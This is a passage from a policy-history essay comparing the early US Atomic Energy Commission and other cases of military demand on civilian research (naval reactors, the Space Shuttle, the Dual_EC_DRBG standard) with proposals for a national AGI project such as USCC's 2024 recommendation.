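The next expansion began in Congress, where McMahon asked the Commission in 1951 what it would cost to raise its capacity by 50%, 100% or 150%. The estimates ranged from $2 billion to $7 billion. In January 1952 the National Security Council approved a program of about $4.9 billion, to be completed in 1957.

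| Approved | Main additions | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| May 1950 | Two reactors, later sited at Savannah River, South Carolina | 1953 |
| October 1950 | Three more reactors at Savannah River; uranium enrichment at Paducah, Kentucky | 1954 |
| January 1952 | Two large reactors at Hanford; enrichment at Portsmouth, Ohio; additions at Oak Ridge and Paducah | Portsmouth in 1954, Hanford in 1955 |

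Buck gives a lower total of $3 billion for the whole three-year program. The two figures may be consistent, because Buck counts three years of construction and the $4.9 billion was an advance estimate for work that would take longer. The Commission's contractors had about 68,000 workers in 1950 and 136,000 in 1952, including 39,000 at Savannah River, according to Hewlett and Duncan.

The commissioners had little basis for saying no. In late 1951 one of them, T. Keith Glennan, could not accept the Joint Chiefs' goals, but he also could not judge how much expansion the country needed. Only the military knew how many targets it had in mind, and it was slow to explain its requirements.

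The Commission also gave way on a second weapons laboratory and on custody of the bombs. It turned down Teller's request for the laboratory, so he took his case to the Joint Committee and the Department of Defense. By March 1952 he had so many allies that the Commission gave in, and the laboratory at Livermore, California, was open by September. The Commission had kept physical custody of the bombs as a sign of civilian control, but in July 1950 it agreed to send non-nuclear parts to bases in Britain. Complete weapons followed in 1951, and by 1956 the military held most of the stockpile.

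An agreement of March 21, 1953, formalized the relationship between the Department of Defense and the Commission. The Department would set the specifications for weapons, and the Commission would develop and produce them. The Commission had already tested its first hydrogen device in the Pacific in November 1952, and it exploded with more than 500 times the force of the first atomic test.

### Where the money went

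The table gives the Commission's spending in millions of dollars, from the appendices of Hewlett and Duncan. The fiscal years ended on June 30. The last two columns combine reactor development with research in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine.

| Fiscal year | Total | Materials and weapons | Construction of plants | Research and reactors | Share for research and reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
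| 1947 | 318.3 | 167.4 | 59.1 | 24.5 | 7.7% |
| 1948 | 462.6 | 141.0 | 134.4 | 53.4 | 11.5% |
| 1949 | 631.9 | 203.0 | 255.5 | 60.6 | 9.6% |
| 1950 | 670.9 | 280.5 | 256.1 | 78.2 | 11.7% |
| 1951 | 953.8 | 351.9 | 459.2 | 95.6 | 10.0% |
| 1952 | 1,766.4 | 507.5 | 1,082.2 | 123.6 | 7.0% |

The Commission changed its accounting categories during these years, so the rows are not strictly comparable. For example, construction in 1947 and 1948 includes research buildings. Weapons have their own line only from 1949, and their cost rose from $92.4 million that year to $229.2 million in 1952.

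Between 1949 and 1952, the Commission doubled its spending on research and reactors, but their share of total spending fell by about a quarter. The share for materials, weapons and new plants rose from 73% to 90%. Some of that spending was not purely military, since plants that enrich uranium for bombs can also enrich it for power stations, but the government was building them for weapons.

The research column also includes military work. Two of the five experimental reactors the Commission approved in this period were for submarines. Excluding reactors, research spending rose from $41.3 million to $59.2 million, but its share fell from 6.5% to 3.4%. The biologists also spent part of their time on weapons, because their division tracked the fallout from tests.

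Whether all this counts as redirection depends on what it is compared with. The charter put defense first, and the civilian programs got more money each year, so in one sense they lost nothing. The 1947 limit on fissionable material is a clearer case of redirection, because material used in bombs was not available for experiments. Truman approved the limit through the proper procedure but in secret, so the public had no chance to object.

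### What survived

The Commission also continued civilian work. It built up regional laboratories at Argonne in Illinois, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Brookhaven in New York and Berkeley in California, and it funded hundreds of research contracts at universities and other institutions. Oak Ridge became the country's largest supplier of radioisotopes, radioactive forms of elements that doctors use in treatment and scientists use as tracers. It also ran the world's largest program in radiation genetics.

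On December 20, 1951, engineers from Argonne produced a token amount of electricity from an experimental reactor in Idaho, which showed that atomic power was possible. General Electric had been designing a reactor that would make new fuel while generating electricity, but the Commission canceled it in March 1950 after growing technical trouble. The company applied what it had learned to a submarine reactor. Naval work would later shape the civilian industry as well.

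The programs that lasted were cheap and took little from the weapons program. Isotopes are the best example. They were by-products of reactors the Commission was already running, and they were the one material for which Congress had written a civilian preference into the Act. It is hard to tell how much that preference helped the isotope program last, since the weapons designers had no use for most of the isotopes.

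Larger civilian plans had to wait until the military had enough uranium. President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful atomic technology with the world in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. By 1954, according to Buck, the country had enough uranium for its military needs and could turn its attention to peaceful uses.

### Weighing the explanations

Anders and colleagues trace the Commission's priorities to its charter, the Atomic Energy Act. They read the phrase "paramount objective" as meaning that developing and testing weapons would come first. But the priorities changed while the wording stayed the same. It covered both the small program of 1947 and the huge one of 1952. When Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 so that companies could own reactors, it kept defense as the "paramount objective", yet the Commission then began to promote civilian power in earnest. The phrase is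 still in the US Code. Military programs continued to take most of the budget into the 1960s, so the clause may help explain why defense remained the top priority, but it cannot explain why the Commission's priorities changed when they did.

Foreign threats explain the timing much better. Spending on new plants was flat between fiscal 1949 and 1950, rose by 79% in the year the Korean War began, and more than doubled the year after. But they were not the whole cause either. The limit on non-weapon uses dates from April 1947, and the Joint Chiefs made their large request in May 1949, three months before the Soviet test. Relations with Moscow were already bad, but the military would probably have wanted more than a handful of unassembled bombs in almost any circumstances.

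Congress added to the pressure for weapons. The Joint Committee was supposed to oversee the Commission on the public's behalf, but its leaders wanted more weapons, sooner, than the commissioners did. Even McMahon, who seems to have believed that civilians should run the program, seems to have thought its main product should be bombs. His example suggests that a legislature may not protect a developer's civilian purposes, even when its leaders support civilian control.

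The Commission's inheritance mattered most at the beginning. The Army had left it about 50,000 contract workers, along with reactors, enrichment plants and a laboratory that all existed to make bombs. Converting them to other work would have taken years. Inheritance explains less over time, because by 1953 the Commission itself had built much of the production complex and could have built some different plants if it had wanted them.

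The last condition, the lack of civilian customers, may be the most important, though historians of the bomb tend to treat it as background. In 1947 nobody had generated useful electricity from a reactor. The first full-scale nuclear power plant reached full power in December 1957, and the Commission did not permit a utility to build one that could compete with ordinary power stations without government help until December 1964. While the Commission was setting its priorities, no industry depended on it for fuel or had reason to complain when the military took the uranium.

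The law was partly to blame. According to the *Official History of the USAEC 1950-60*, the Commission's secretary, Roy Snapp, wanted to remind the newly elected Eisenhower in late 1952 that the law still required the Commission to own every nuclear facility and all the fuel. Large companies such as du Pont and General Electric were deeply involved, but as contractors running the Commission's plants. They earned their money from the weapons program and had no product of their own to defend. A less restrictive law might have produced a civilian lobby sooner, though it could not have made reactors competitive in 1950.

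### Could another charter have changed the result?

If Congress had left out the paramount clause and listed defense and public welfare as equals, Truman would still have been commander in chief, the authority he cited when he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. He would also still have set production each year. Lilienthal might have had a better argument, but he probably would not have won with it in the months after the Soviet test.

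A fixed share for civilian work would have done more. If Congress had reserved 10% of spending for research and reactors, those programs would have received $176.6 million in fiscal 1952 instead of $123.6 million. The extra $53 million was 3% of the Commission's budget, so the government could have afforded it without giving up any major weapons plant. The rule would also have had to reserve fissionable material, because civilian programs could not buy plutonium that the president had assigned to bombs. And Congress would have had to keep the rule in wartime, while McMahon was asking how to double production.

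Congress could also have created two agencies, one for weapons and one for everything else. The civilian agency would have kept to its purpose more easily. But the weapons agency would presumably have received Hanford and Oak Ridge, and the civilian agency would have had to ask it for fuel.

Diplomacy was the most likely way to a different outcome, because a charter can shape how an organization responds to its most powerful customer but has little influence over how much that customer wants. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should develop atomic energy, but the Soviet Union did not agree. The U.S. Congress had allowed for an agreement in the 1946 Act, which said that a later treaty would override any conflicting part of the statute. With a working agreement, the demand for bombs might have been much smaller, and the same charter could have governed a mostly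 civilian program.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Commission grew out of a weapons project, while the leading AI developers grew out of commercial research funded by private capital and already have the customers that the Commission lacked. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract is tiny compared with its total revenue. Nobody outside the government could have noticed when Truman limited the use of plutonium, but if the military took over a large part of OpenAI's computing capacity, millions of people and many businesses would notice within days and complain.

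The Commission's legal monopoly also mattered. A physicist who disliked its priorities could not start a rival organization, because no one else could lawfully own fissionable material, and in 1950 only the Commission could build a plant to make plutonium in quantity. AI researchers and customers, by contrast, can move to another company, and investors can pay for more chips if the government is using the existing ones.

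Military and civilian uses should compete less for resources in AI than they did in atomic energy. Plutonium put in a warhead stays there, but a chip can be reused when a military job ends, and one trained model can serve civilian and military customers at once. Competition would be greatest during a large training run, when one project may need most of the available chips for months.

These differences apply to today's AI industry, and a government charter could remove several of them. If Congress merged the main developers into one national project, barred it from selling to the public and classified its research, the project would look much like the Commission of 1947. It would have a single owner, a president with the final say and no outside customers to defend its civilian work. Without commercial sales, it would also depend more on military and intelligence money.

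Some of the pressures on the Commission could recur even without a monopoly. A rival's sudden success could create the same urgency that the Soviet test did, and a president could again decide that national security required a crash program. A developer's board would also have the commissioners' trouble judging military requirements, since it could not easily dispute a request whose justification was secret. But these are inferences from a single case in which almost every condition favored the military. The case shows how far a civilian body can go toward weapons when it has little reason not to, so it offers less guidance about a developer with a large civilian business to protect.

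## Does military demand divert civilian research or enlarge it?

Military demand has both diverted and enlarged civilian research, sometimes in the same program. It usually brings money and people into a field, and civilians often benefit from the results. But when military and civilian users have to share one design, the military's needs can shape it for decades, even after the military has lost interest. Three later cases and several economic studies offer better evidence than the early Atomic Energy Commission, which had almost no civilian customers who could lose out.

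### From submarine to power station

The pressurized water reactor, now the most common type in nuclear power stations, was first developed to power submarines. Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who ran nuclear propulsion for both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, chose the design because he needed a compact and reliable reactor. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955.

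By then Rickover's team was working on a power station. It had been developing a larger reactor for an aircraft carrier, but the Eisenhower administration canceled that project in 1953 to save money, and the Commission redirected the work to a civilian plant. The Naval Submarine League attributes the team's new assignment to its success with submarines. Duquesne Light, a Pittsburgh utility, was interested in the plant partly because the city had restricted smoke. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, the Commission paid most of the cost. The plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began sending electricity to the grid in December 1957. It produced 60 megawatts, enough at the time for a city of 100,000 people.

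The engineers changed the submarine reactor's design for use on land. They surrounded a core of highly enriched uranium with a "blanket" of natural uranium, made from uranium oxide pellets in metal tubes, a form of fuel that power stations still use. The Commission's five-year program of 1954 also funded other designs, covering five types of reactor, only one of them naval. But companies entering the business mostly did not build on that wider research. They enlarged the Navy's design, while nearly all the main reactor research stayed in the national laboratories, as Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* recounts.

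*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) used this history to illustrate a theory about competing technologies that improve with use. Suppose the first plant of design A costs $100 million, the first plant of design B would cost $90 million, and every doubling in the number of plants cuts the cost of either by 10%. If the Navy pays for the first eight plants of design A, the eighth will cost about $73 million. A utility will then choose A over B, an outcome economists call lock-in, even though B would have cost only $66 million with the same experience.

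Cowan believes that something similar happened with light water reactors, which use ordinary water and include the pressurized type. He reports that they are considered inferior to other designs, and he attributes their dominance largely to the Navy's early work on them. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* agrees that factors outside the technology drove the choice, but adds that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, so Shippingport did not settle the contest by itself. General Electric and Westinghouse did much to settle it in the mid-1960s by selling light water plants at fixed prices and at a heavy loss.

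One objection to Cowan's argument is that light water may not have been inferior. In 1965 Britain chose an advanced gas-cooled reactor over the American pressurized type, and the economist David Henderson later judged this one of the British government's biggest policy errors, as Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* explains. Henderson's view does not refute Cowan, because the American design already had years of naval and commercial experience by 1965, which is the advantage Cowan describes. Nobody has compared the two designs after equal investment, and such a comparison is unlikely.

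A more serious problem for the theory is that American nuclear plants became more expensive in the 1970s as utilities built more of them. If experience did not reduce costs, part of the theory's explanation fails, though the early lead could still have mattered in other ways, such as by giving regulators and suppliers a familiar design. Lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada, which did not enrich uranium, developed a successful reactor that used natural uranium and heavy water.

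Military programs also influenced the alternatives. Britain's gas-cooled reactors descended from reactors that made plutonium for bombs. Light water reactors need enriched uranium, and the United States had plenty because it had built huge enrichment plants for its weapons. Without Rickover, civilian nuclear power might have grown out of a different military program.

The Navy's demand therefore enlarged civilian nuclear power at first. Utilities got a working reactor sooner, and others paid for most of its development. Any loss was in the alternatives that companies did not pursue. The Commission's accounts would not have shown this loss, because spending on civilian reactors was rising throughout.

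### What the Air Force wanted from the Space Shuttle

Rickover developed his reactor before utilities wanted one, but NASA sought military support for the Space Shuttle while it was still choosing the design. NASA wanted a reusable spacecraft to follow the Apollo moon landings, but its budget was falling. The economic case for the program depended on frequent flights, so the Shuttle would have to replace most other American rockets, including those that launched military satellites. The Air Force had a strong bargaining position because it already had working rockets and could wait.

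The Air Force asked for a cargo bay 15 feet wide and 60 feet long that could hold 50,000 to 65,000 pounds, according to NASA's *The Flight of STS-1*, an account of the first Shuttle mission. It also wanted long "cross-range", the distance a spacecraft can glide to either side of its path as it returns from orbit. The Air Force wanted to be able to launch from Vandenberg in California, orbit the Earth once over the poles, and land back at the base. One orbit takes about 90 minutes, during which the Earth's rotation carries Vandenberg nearly 1,300 miles east, so the Shuttle would have to glide that far sideways to reach the runway.

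Maxime Faget, NASA's leading spacecraft designer, had proposed an orbiter with short, straight wings. He acknowledged that its cross-range would be at most 230 miles, and that extending it would add weight in thermal protection. The design could not meet the Air Force's requirement, so NASA chose a delta wing, a triangular shape that gives more lift at high speed. The orbiter could now glide much farther, but it spent longer in the heat of reentry and needed a heavier heat shield.

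The shuttle's design reflected NASA's needs as well as the Air Force's. NASA wanted a large bay because it hoped to carry pieces of a future space station, and its own payload requirement was about 50,000 pounds. The delta wing also had civilian uses. American Spacecraft's *What Shaped the Design* notes that a shuttle might need to maneuver from side to side for an emergency landing. The Air Force's demands mattered most at the end of 1971, when White House budget officials were pressing for a smaller and cheaper vehicle. According to the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*, budget director George Shultz decided that a shuttle meant to serve the whole nation should have the full capability NASA hoped for and the Air Force demanded. Military demand therefore helped NASA get a bigger program than it might otherwise have had.

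The Air Force did not stay with the Shuttle for long. It had never paid for developing the orbiter, though it spent billions of dollars on a Shuttle launch site at Vandenberg. By 1985 it had won permission to buy a new series of conventional rockets as a backup. After the *Challenger* disaster in January 1986, it moved most of its satellites to such rockets and mothballed the site. The last mission devoted to a military payload flew in December 1992, but NASA kept flying the Shuttle until 2011. No Shuttle took off from Vandenberg or flew the one-orbit mission that had required so much cross-range.

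NASA had accepted permanent design compromises in return for support that the Air Force could withdraw. The trade may still have been reasonable in 1971, because without the Air Force there might have been no Shuttle. If NASA made a mistake, it was letting a customer that was not paying for development set requirements without committing to use the result. NASA could not afford a second orbiter design, so every civilian flight carried wings and a heat shield designed for a military mission that never took place. A developer that builds a special version of a model for a military customer, by contrast, can later drop that version.

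### The NSA and the flawed standard

A security agency can also change a civilian body's work without taking money or staff from it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, sets cryptographic standards for the government's unclassified systems, and companies around the world adopt them. The law directs NIST to consult the NSA, which has expertise that NIST needs. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it can benefit from a weak standard.

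In 2006 NIST published a standard with several methods, including Dual_EC_DRBG, for generating the random numbers that computers need to make encryption keys. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, said that "NSA provided Dual EC DRBG." He added in a set of conference slides, *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (Kelsey, 2014), that there had been many reasons to reject or modify it.

The method relies on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to work backward from the result to the number. The generator holds a secret number *s*. At each step it does three things:

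- It multiplies Q by *s* and publishes most of the horizontal coordinate of the result as its "random" output.
- It multiplies P by *s* and takes the horizontal coordinate of that result as the next secret number.
- It repeats the process with the new number.

The generator is dangerous if whoever chose the points P and Q knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. That person can take one output and try the roughly 65,000 possible values of the 16 bits the generator left out, which takes a computer very little time. One of them gives the full point *s*Q. Multiplying it by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, and the horizontal coordinate of *s*P is the next secret number. From then on, the person can predict everything the generator produces, including other people's keys. Nobody else can do this, because finding *d* from the points alone is infeasible.

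The NSA supplied the points, and the standard did not show how the agency had chosen them. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the possible back door in August 2007, but NIST kept the method for six more years. In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the weakness was deliberate, and NIST advised everyone to stop using the method. About 70 government vendors were still using it, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014). NIST removed it from the draft revision of the standard in April 2014. The NSA has not publicly admitted to planting a back door, and nobody outside the agency is known to have seen *d*. Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop the method after 2007 was regrettable.

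NIST asked its main advisory committee to review what had gone wrong. The committee convened a panel of outside experts, who found procedural weaknesses that had let the algorithm into the standard despite cryptographers' concerns, as NIST acknowledged. The committee recommended involving more academics and companies, hiring more cryptographers and clarifying NIST's relationship with the NSA, according to the summary in NIST (2014). It did not ask NIST to stop taking the NSA's advice, but said that NIST "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted", as quoted in Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*.

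That recommendation depends on the one about staff. NIST always had the legal right to say no, but a small team could not easily argue with an agency that employed far more cryptographers. Openness also helps, because it lets a small team borrow outside expertise. NIST had already chosen its main encryption standard of 2001 through an open international competition, and it later used another to choose standards meant to resist quantum computers. The 2006 process was open enough for outsiders to find the flaw, but their finding did not oblige NIST to act.

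Ronald Rivest, one of the experts on the panel, thought the direct damage from a back door might be small, since few people may have used the method. He was more worried about NIST's credibility, because its other standards written with the NSA would also need review. An AI developer that let a security agency adjust its safety tests would run a similar risk, because one compromised test could make customers doubt all of them, including those the agency had never touched.

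### Did military money change physics?

Historians of physics have debated since the 1980s whether military money can divert a whole science. In a 1987 article on quantum electronics, Paul Forman argued that it changed what American physicists studied between 1940 and 1960. He thought they turned toward devices and techniques the military could use and away from a deeper understanding of nature, while believing they were still following their own interests. The scale of the funding makes his claim plausible. The military supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to Forman's figures in Kaiser (2020), *Cold War Classroom*, a lecture at MIT. These figures seem to count the Atomic Energy Commission as military, although it also paid for particle accelerators that had little to do with weapons.

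Quantum electronics suited Forman's purpose. The field grew out of the maser, a microwave amplifier that preceded the laser. In 1958 the Office of Naval Research asked Charles Townes, one of the maser's inventors, to organize a conference on technological uses of effects like the maser's. Townes was also negotiating an Air Force contract. He and his committee called the meeting "Quantum Electronics", a name that placed the subject between physics and engineering. The Navy office thus helped bring the field together and shape how people saw it.

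Stuart Leslie made a broader version of the argument in a 1993 book on MIT and Stanford, writing that in many disciplines the military "set the paradigm for postwar American science". Understanding Society's *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) quotes him on how the armed forces created whole laboratories under university management, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for air defense.

Daniel Kevles replied to Forman in 1990 that the military could not have diverted physicists from a purer physics, because none existed. Physics is what physicists do, and what they do has always depended on who pays and what instruments they have. Without military funding, American physics would probably have been much smaller, rather than the same physics with the weapons work removed.

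*Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), a later study of physicists' papers, weakens Forman's case in the field he chose. It found that scientists in quantum electronics and quantum optics who worked on military devices were pursuing fundamental questions at the same time. This is evidence about individual physicists, but it is less useful for judging the field as a whole, because students who never entered a neglected specialty left no papers to count.

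Forman seems right that military money changed the mix of research, and Kevles seems right that nobody can say what the correct mix would have been. Kevles's point matters less for a chartered developer, because critics could compare its work with the purposes stated in its charter instead of an imagined version of pure AI research.

### Does defense research crowd out private research?

Economists have studied the narrower, measurable question of whether companies spend more or less of their own money on research when a government spends more on defense research. Companies might spend less, an effect called crowding out, because scientists and engineers are scarce. If the number of specialists in a field cannot grow quickly, a government project can only hire them away from other work. Companies might instead spend more, an effect called crowding in, because they can reuse laboratories and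 training that the government has paid for.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied 26 industries in 26 developed countries from 1987 to 2009. Governments may favor industries that are already growing or ones in trouble, so simply comparing industries that received a lot of public money with those that received little could mislead. The economists instead used changes in national defense research budgets, which rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks and have little to do with an industry's prospects. They predicted how much of each country's total would go to each industry, based on how the United States and France had divided theirs. They then used the prediction to isolate the effect of public research money on private spending a year later.

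The preferred estimate is that a 10% increase in publicly funded research in an industry leads its companies to spend about 5% more of their own money on research (an elasticity of 0.518). In the American aerospace industry, $3.0 billion of defense research in 2002 would have produced about $1.9 billion of additional private research, or 64 cents per dollar. Excluding the United States or France, or controlling for tax credits, gave similar results. Changes in other military spending, such as wages, did not predict private research, which suggests that companies were not just responding to an expected increase in military orders.

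The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. With a standard error of 0.204, the elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. American defense research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this added only 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. They caution that they did not compare defense with other kinds of public research. A government that wanted more civilian innovation might do better to pay for it directly.

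The result is also harder to apply here because private research is not necessarily civilian research. A company can spend its own money on research to win a military contract, and Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, found evidence that companies do. They matched $4.2 trillion in federal contracts to publicly traded American companies. A longer version, Cioaca's doctoral dissertation *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (2025), covers 4,520 companies between 1980 and 2015. An extra $10 million in research contracts led a company to spend $5.3 million more of its own money on research. Its scientists published 3% more papers, and it employed 12% more renowned scientists, but it did not obtain more patents.

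Belenzon and Cioaca attribute this to the prospect of later orders. A company that does well in the research stage can often win the production contract without competition, so it invests its own money to improve its chances. Of the companies that won a research contract, 81% later received at least one noncompetitive production contract, compared with 35% of the others. Research contractors were also much larger, so this difference does not prove the explanation. But the effect on research was concentrated in large companies, which can manufacture what they invent, and it weakened after reforms in the 1980s and 1990s separated research contracts from production. The data include civilian agencies as well as the Pentagon, so they show how companies respond to a powerful government customer in general.

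Crowding in may enlarge research and redirect it at the same time. If a developer spends an extra $5 million of its own on research to please a customer, its research budget grows, but the customer has influenced how it uses the extra money. For a chartered developer, that money might come from funds Congress intended for safety or public services.

How the military solicits research may matter as much as how much it pays. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of U.S. Air Force research competition for small companies. In the conventional kind, officials specified what they wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. After 2018, the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the service might need. In both kinds, three evaluators scored each proposal, and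 the scores determined a ranking with a cutoff for awards. Companies just above the cutoff should resemble those just below it, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. The main sample had 2,283 companies that had never won such an award.

| Outcome after winning an open award | Change in probability | Change relative to the sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the program | +11.4 percentage points | 69% |
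| Venture capital investment | +12 points | 178% |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | 79% |
| A highly original patent | +7 points | 194% |

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It made a company more likely to win further awards from the same program, which suggests some companies came to specialize in the Air Force's small research contracts. The difference was not just due to open competitions attracting younger companies with better ideas, because open awards helped even companies that had previously applied to the conventional program, and conventional awards also led to more patents when their topics were less specific.

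One of the four economists worked for the Air Force, and another was an unpaid special employee of the Pentagon, but the comparison relied on rankings and cutoffs that left little room for judgment. The companies and their awards were small, and most companies had a commercial product in mind that they could adapt, so the result is a weak guide to a large developer whose main customer wants something that no civilian would buy.

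### Weapons and science at the Energy Department

The Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's laboratories, still does both kinds of work. In fiscal 2026, Congress gave it roughly $20 billion for nuclear weapons and $8.4 billion for its Office of Science, the largest federal funder of research in the physical sciences. The department therefore received about $2.40 for weapons for every dollar for science. In fiscal 1952, the Commission spent more than $8 on materials and weapons for every dollar of research outside reactor development, even without counting the new plants. The categories do not match exactly, but science clearly gets more money relative to weapons than it did then.

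The ratio does not show whether weapons work takes resources from science. Congress funds the two through separate accounts, so officials cannot freely move money between them. If lawmakers cut the weapons budget, they might spend the savings on science or something else, or not spend them at all.

Supercomputers show more clearly how military and civilian research affect each other. After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992, the weapons laboratories needed much faster computers to simulate explosions, and their orders helped manufacturers develop them. Civilian scientists later bought machines built on the same technology. The Energy Department's weapons and science offices then worked together on a program for the next generation. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, opened in 2022 for mostly civilian research, and El Capitan, at Livermore, followed in 2024 for weapons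 work. Both came from the same manufacturer and use related AMD chips. The weapons program paid for part of the development, but researchers at Oak Ridge do not have to wait for weapons simulations to finish, because those run on other machines.

### When demand diverts

Military demand is most likely to enlarge civilian research when the money can buy more of whatever is scarce. Plutonium was scarce in 1947, and more money could not have produced much of it that year. Computing capacity is easier to expand, as the Energy Department's two machines show, but expanding it takes time. An urgent military job would therefore take chips from an AI developer's other work, whereas a contract that paid for a new data center over three years might not. Skilled people are harder to add than chips, so a shortage of safety specialists could still limit a team of a few dozen, even at a well-funded developer.

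Sharing a design with the military is riskier for civilian work than sharing a budget, because a design is harder to change later. NASA could not redesign the Shuttle's wings when the Air Force left the program. An AI developer can adapt copies of its model for different customers, so the risk would be greatest in decisions that affect every copy, such as what data to train on or whether to keep a safeguard that military users dislike. If the developer made those decisions to suit its largest customer, they would also affect civilian users such as hospitals and schools.

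An agency is also more likely to get something civilians can use if it describes a problem and lets the developer propose a solution. Secrecy would reduce the civilian benefit, because an idea from a classified project cannot reach a civilian product until someone clears it for release. None of the competitions Howell and colleagues studied were classified.

The civilian body needs people who can judge what the security agency tells it, and enough independence to refuse. NIST had the legal authority but too few cryptographers, while NASA had excellent engineers but needed the Air Force's political support. NASA's weakness seems harder to fix. A developer with money can hire more experts, but they will not help much if it expects to lose its budget for refusing.

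## What did the calls for an AGI Manhattan Project and for nationalization propose?

Most calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI would have left the developers in private hands and made the government their most important customer. This would have given military and intelligence agencies a great deal of influence, with no charter to limit it. Supporters of nationalization want the state to take over the developers, but they disagree about why, and therefore about whether military needs should come first.

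Three plans dominated the debate. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the government would take charge of AGI within about four years. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a crash program to build AGI. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up science with AI. The table compares these plans with two forms of state ownership.

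| Plan | Who would own the developer | First customer | Mission | Priority for the military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCC (2024) | Private companies | The federal government, no agency named | Acquire AGI before anyone else | Permitted; the Pentagon would control priority for supplies |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Companies in a joint venture with the government, or contractors | National security agencies | Build superintelligence before China and survive the aftermath | Required at first |
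| Genesis Mission (2025) | The Energy Department owns the platform; companies keep their models | National laboratories | Faster research in science, energy and security | Permitted |
| Government shareholding | Mostly private investors | Unchanged | Unchanged | Permitted |
| Full nationalization | The state | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute |

### USCC's recommendation of November 2024

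Congress created USCC in 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for national security. It can recommend laws but not pass them. Its 12 members unanimously approved the *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024), which has 32 recommendations. The first is for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI.

USCC asked Congress for two specific measures. The first would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to pay for them. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, but a data center takes years to build and pay off. A company with a long government contract could borrow against it. The second measure would direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX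 rating, which obliges suppliers to fill an order ahead of other work. The quoted phrase could cover almost anything from chips to power equipment.

Neither measure would change who owns the companies. USCC did not name the agency that would run the program or the one that would use AGI first. The secretary of defense's role suggests the Pentagon, but a priority rating for the program's supplies does not give the Pentagon a right to use what the program produces. A civilian agency could in principle run the project and get its chips through a Pentagon rating. The plan would therefore give AGI priority over other work in the economy without settling whose needs would come first within the project. The recommendation also includes nothing about safety or public benefit, so a manager could not cite it to justify finishing a safety test before giving a model to the Air Force.

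The goal is unclear. USCC defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, then added that they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system that only equals human ability would meet the first part of that definition but not the second. This ambiguity would matter more in a statute than in a report, because officials could keep emergency powers for as long as they said the program had not reached its goal.

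### The evidence for a Chinese race

The supporting chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), has more evidence of China's general ambition than of a race to AGI. It describes Project 596, the national program that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, and later state programs that helped produce what was once the world's fastest supercomputer. It also reports Chinese work on military AI, including autonomous vehicles and decision-making.

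USCC found, though, that China was having "mixed success" in AI. The United States led in models, cloud services and total compute, and together with like-minded countries it had the advantage in advanced chips. The case for hurrying was that a country with a first-mover advantage in certain technologies could tip the balance of power and keep the economic benefits for decades.

Critics pointed out that the 793-page report hardly mentions AGI outside the recommendation. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the military software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the report did not document such a race. China's best-known AI plan, from 2017, aims for world leadership by 2030 and an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, which sounds more like industrial policy than a plan to build superhuman machines. The critics also found technical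 errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. One compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

The errors are embarrassing, but the lack of evidence is more serious. In USCC's partial defense, its commissioners receive classified briefings, so they may have known things they could not publish, and a plan from 2017 is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024. The day after the report came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, which suggested that China was closer behind than many Americans had thought. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's aim is AGI.

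However, a company's aim is not the same as its government's. In April, Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. He said they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are working on everything from chips to applications. This is one expert's reading of a secretive government, but it fits the published plans better than Helberg's claim does.

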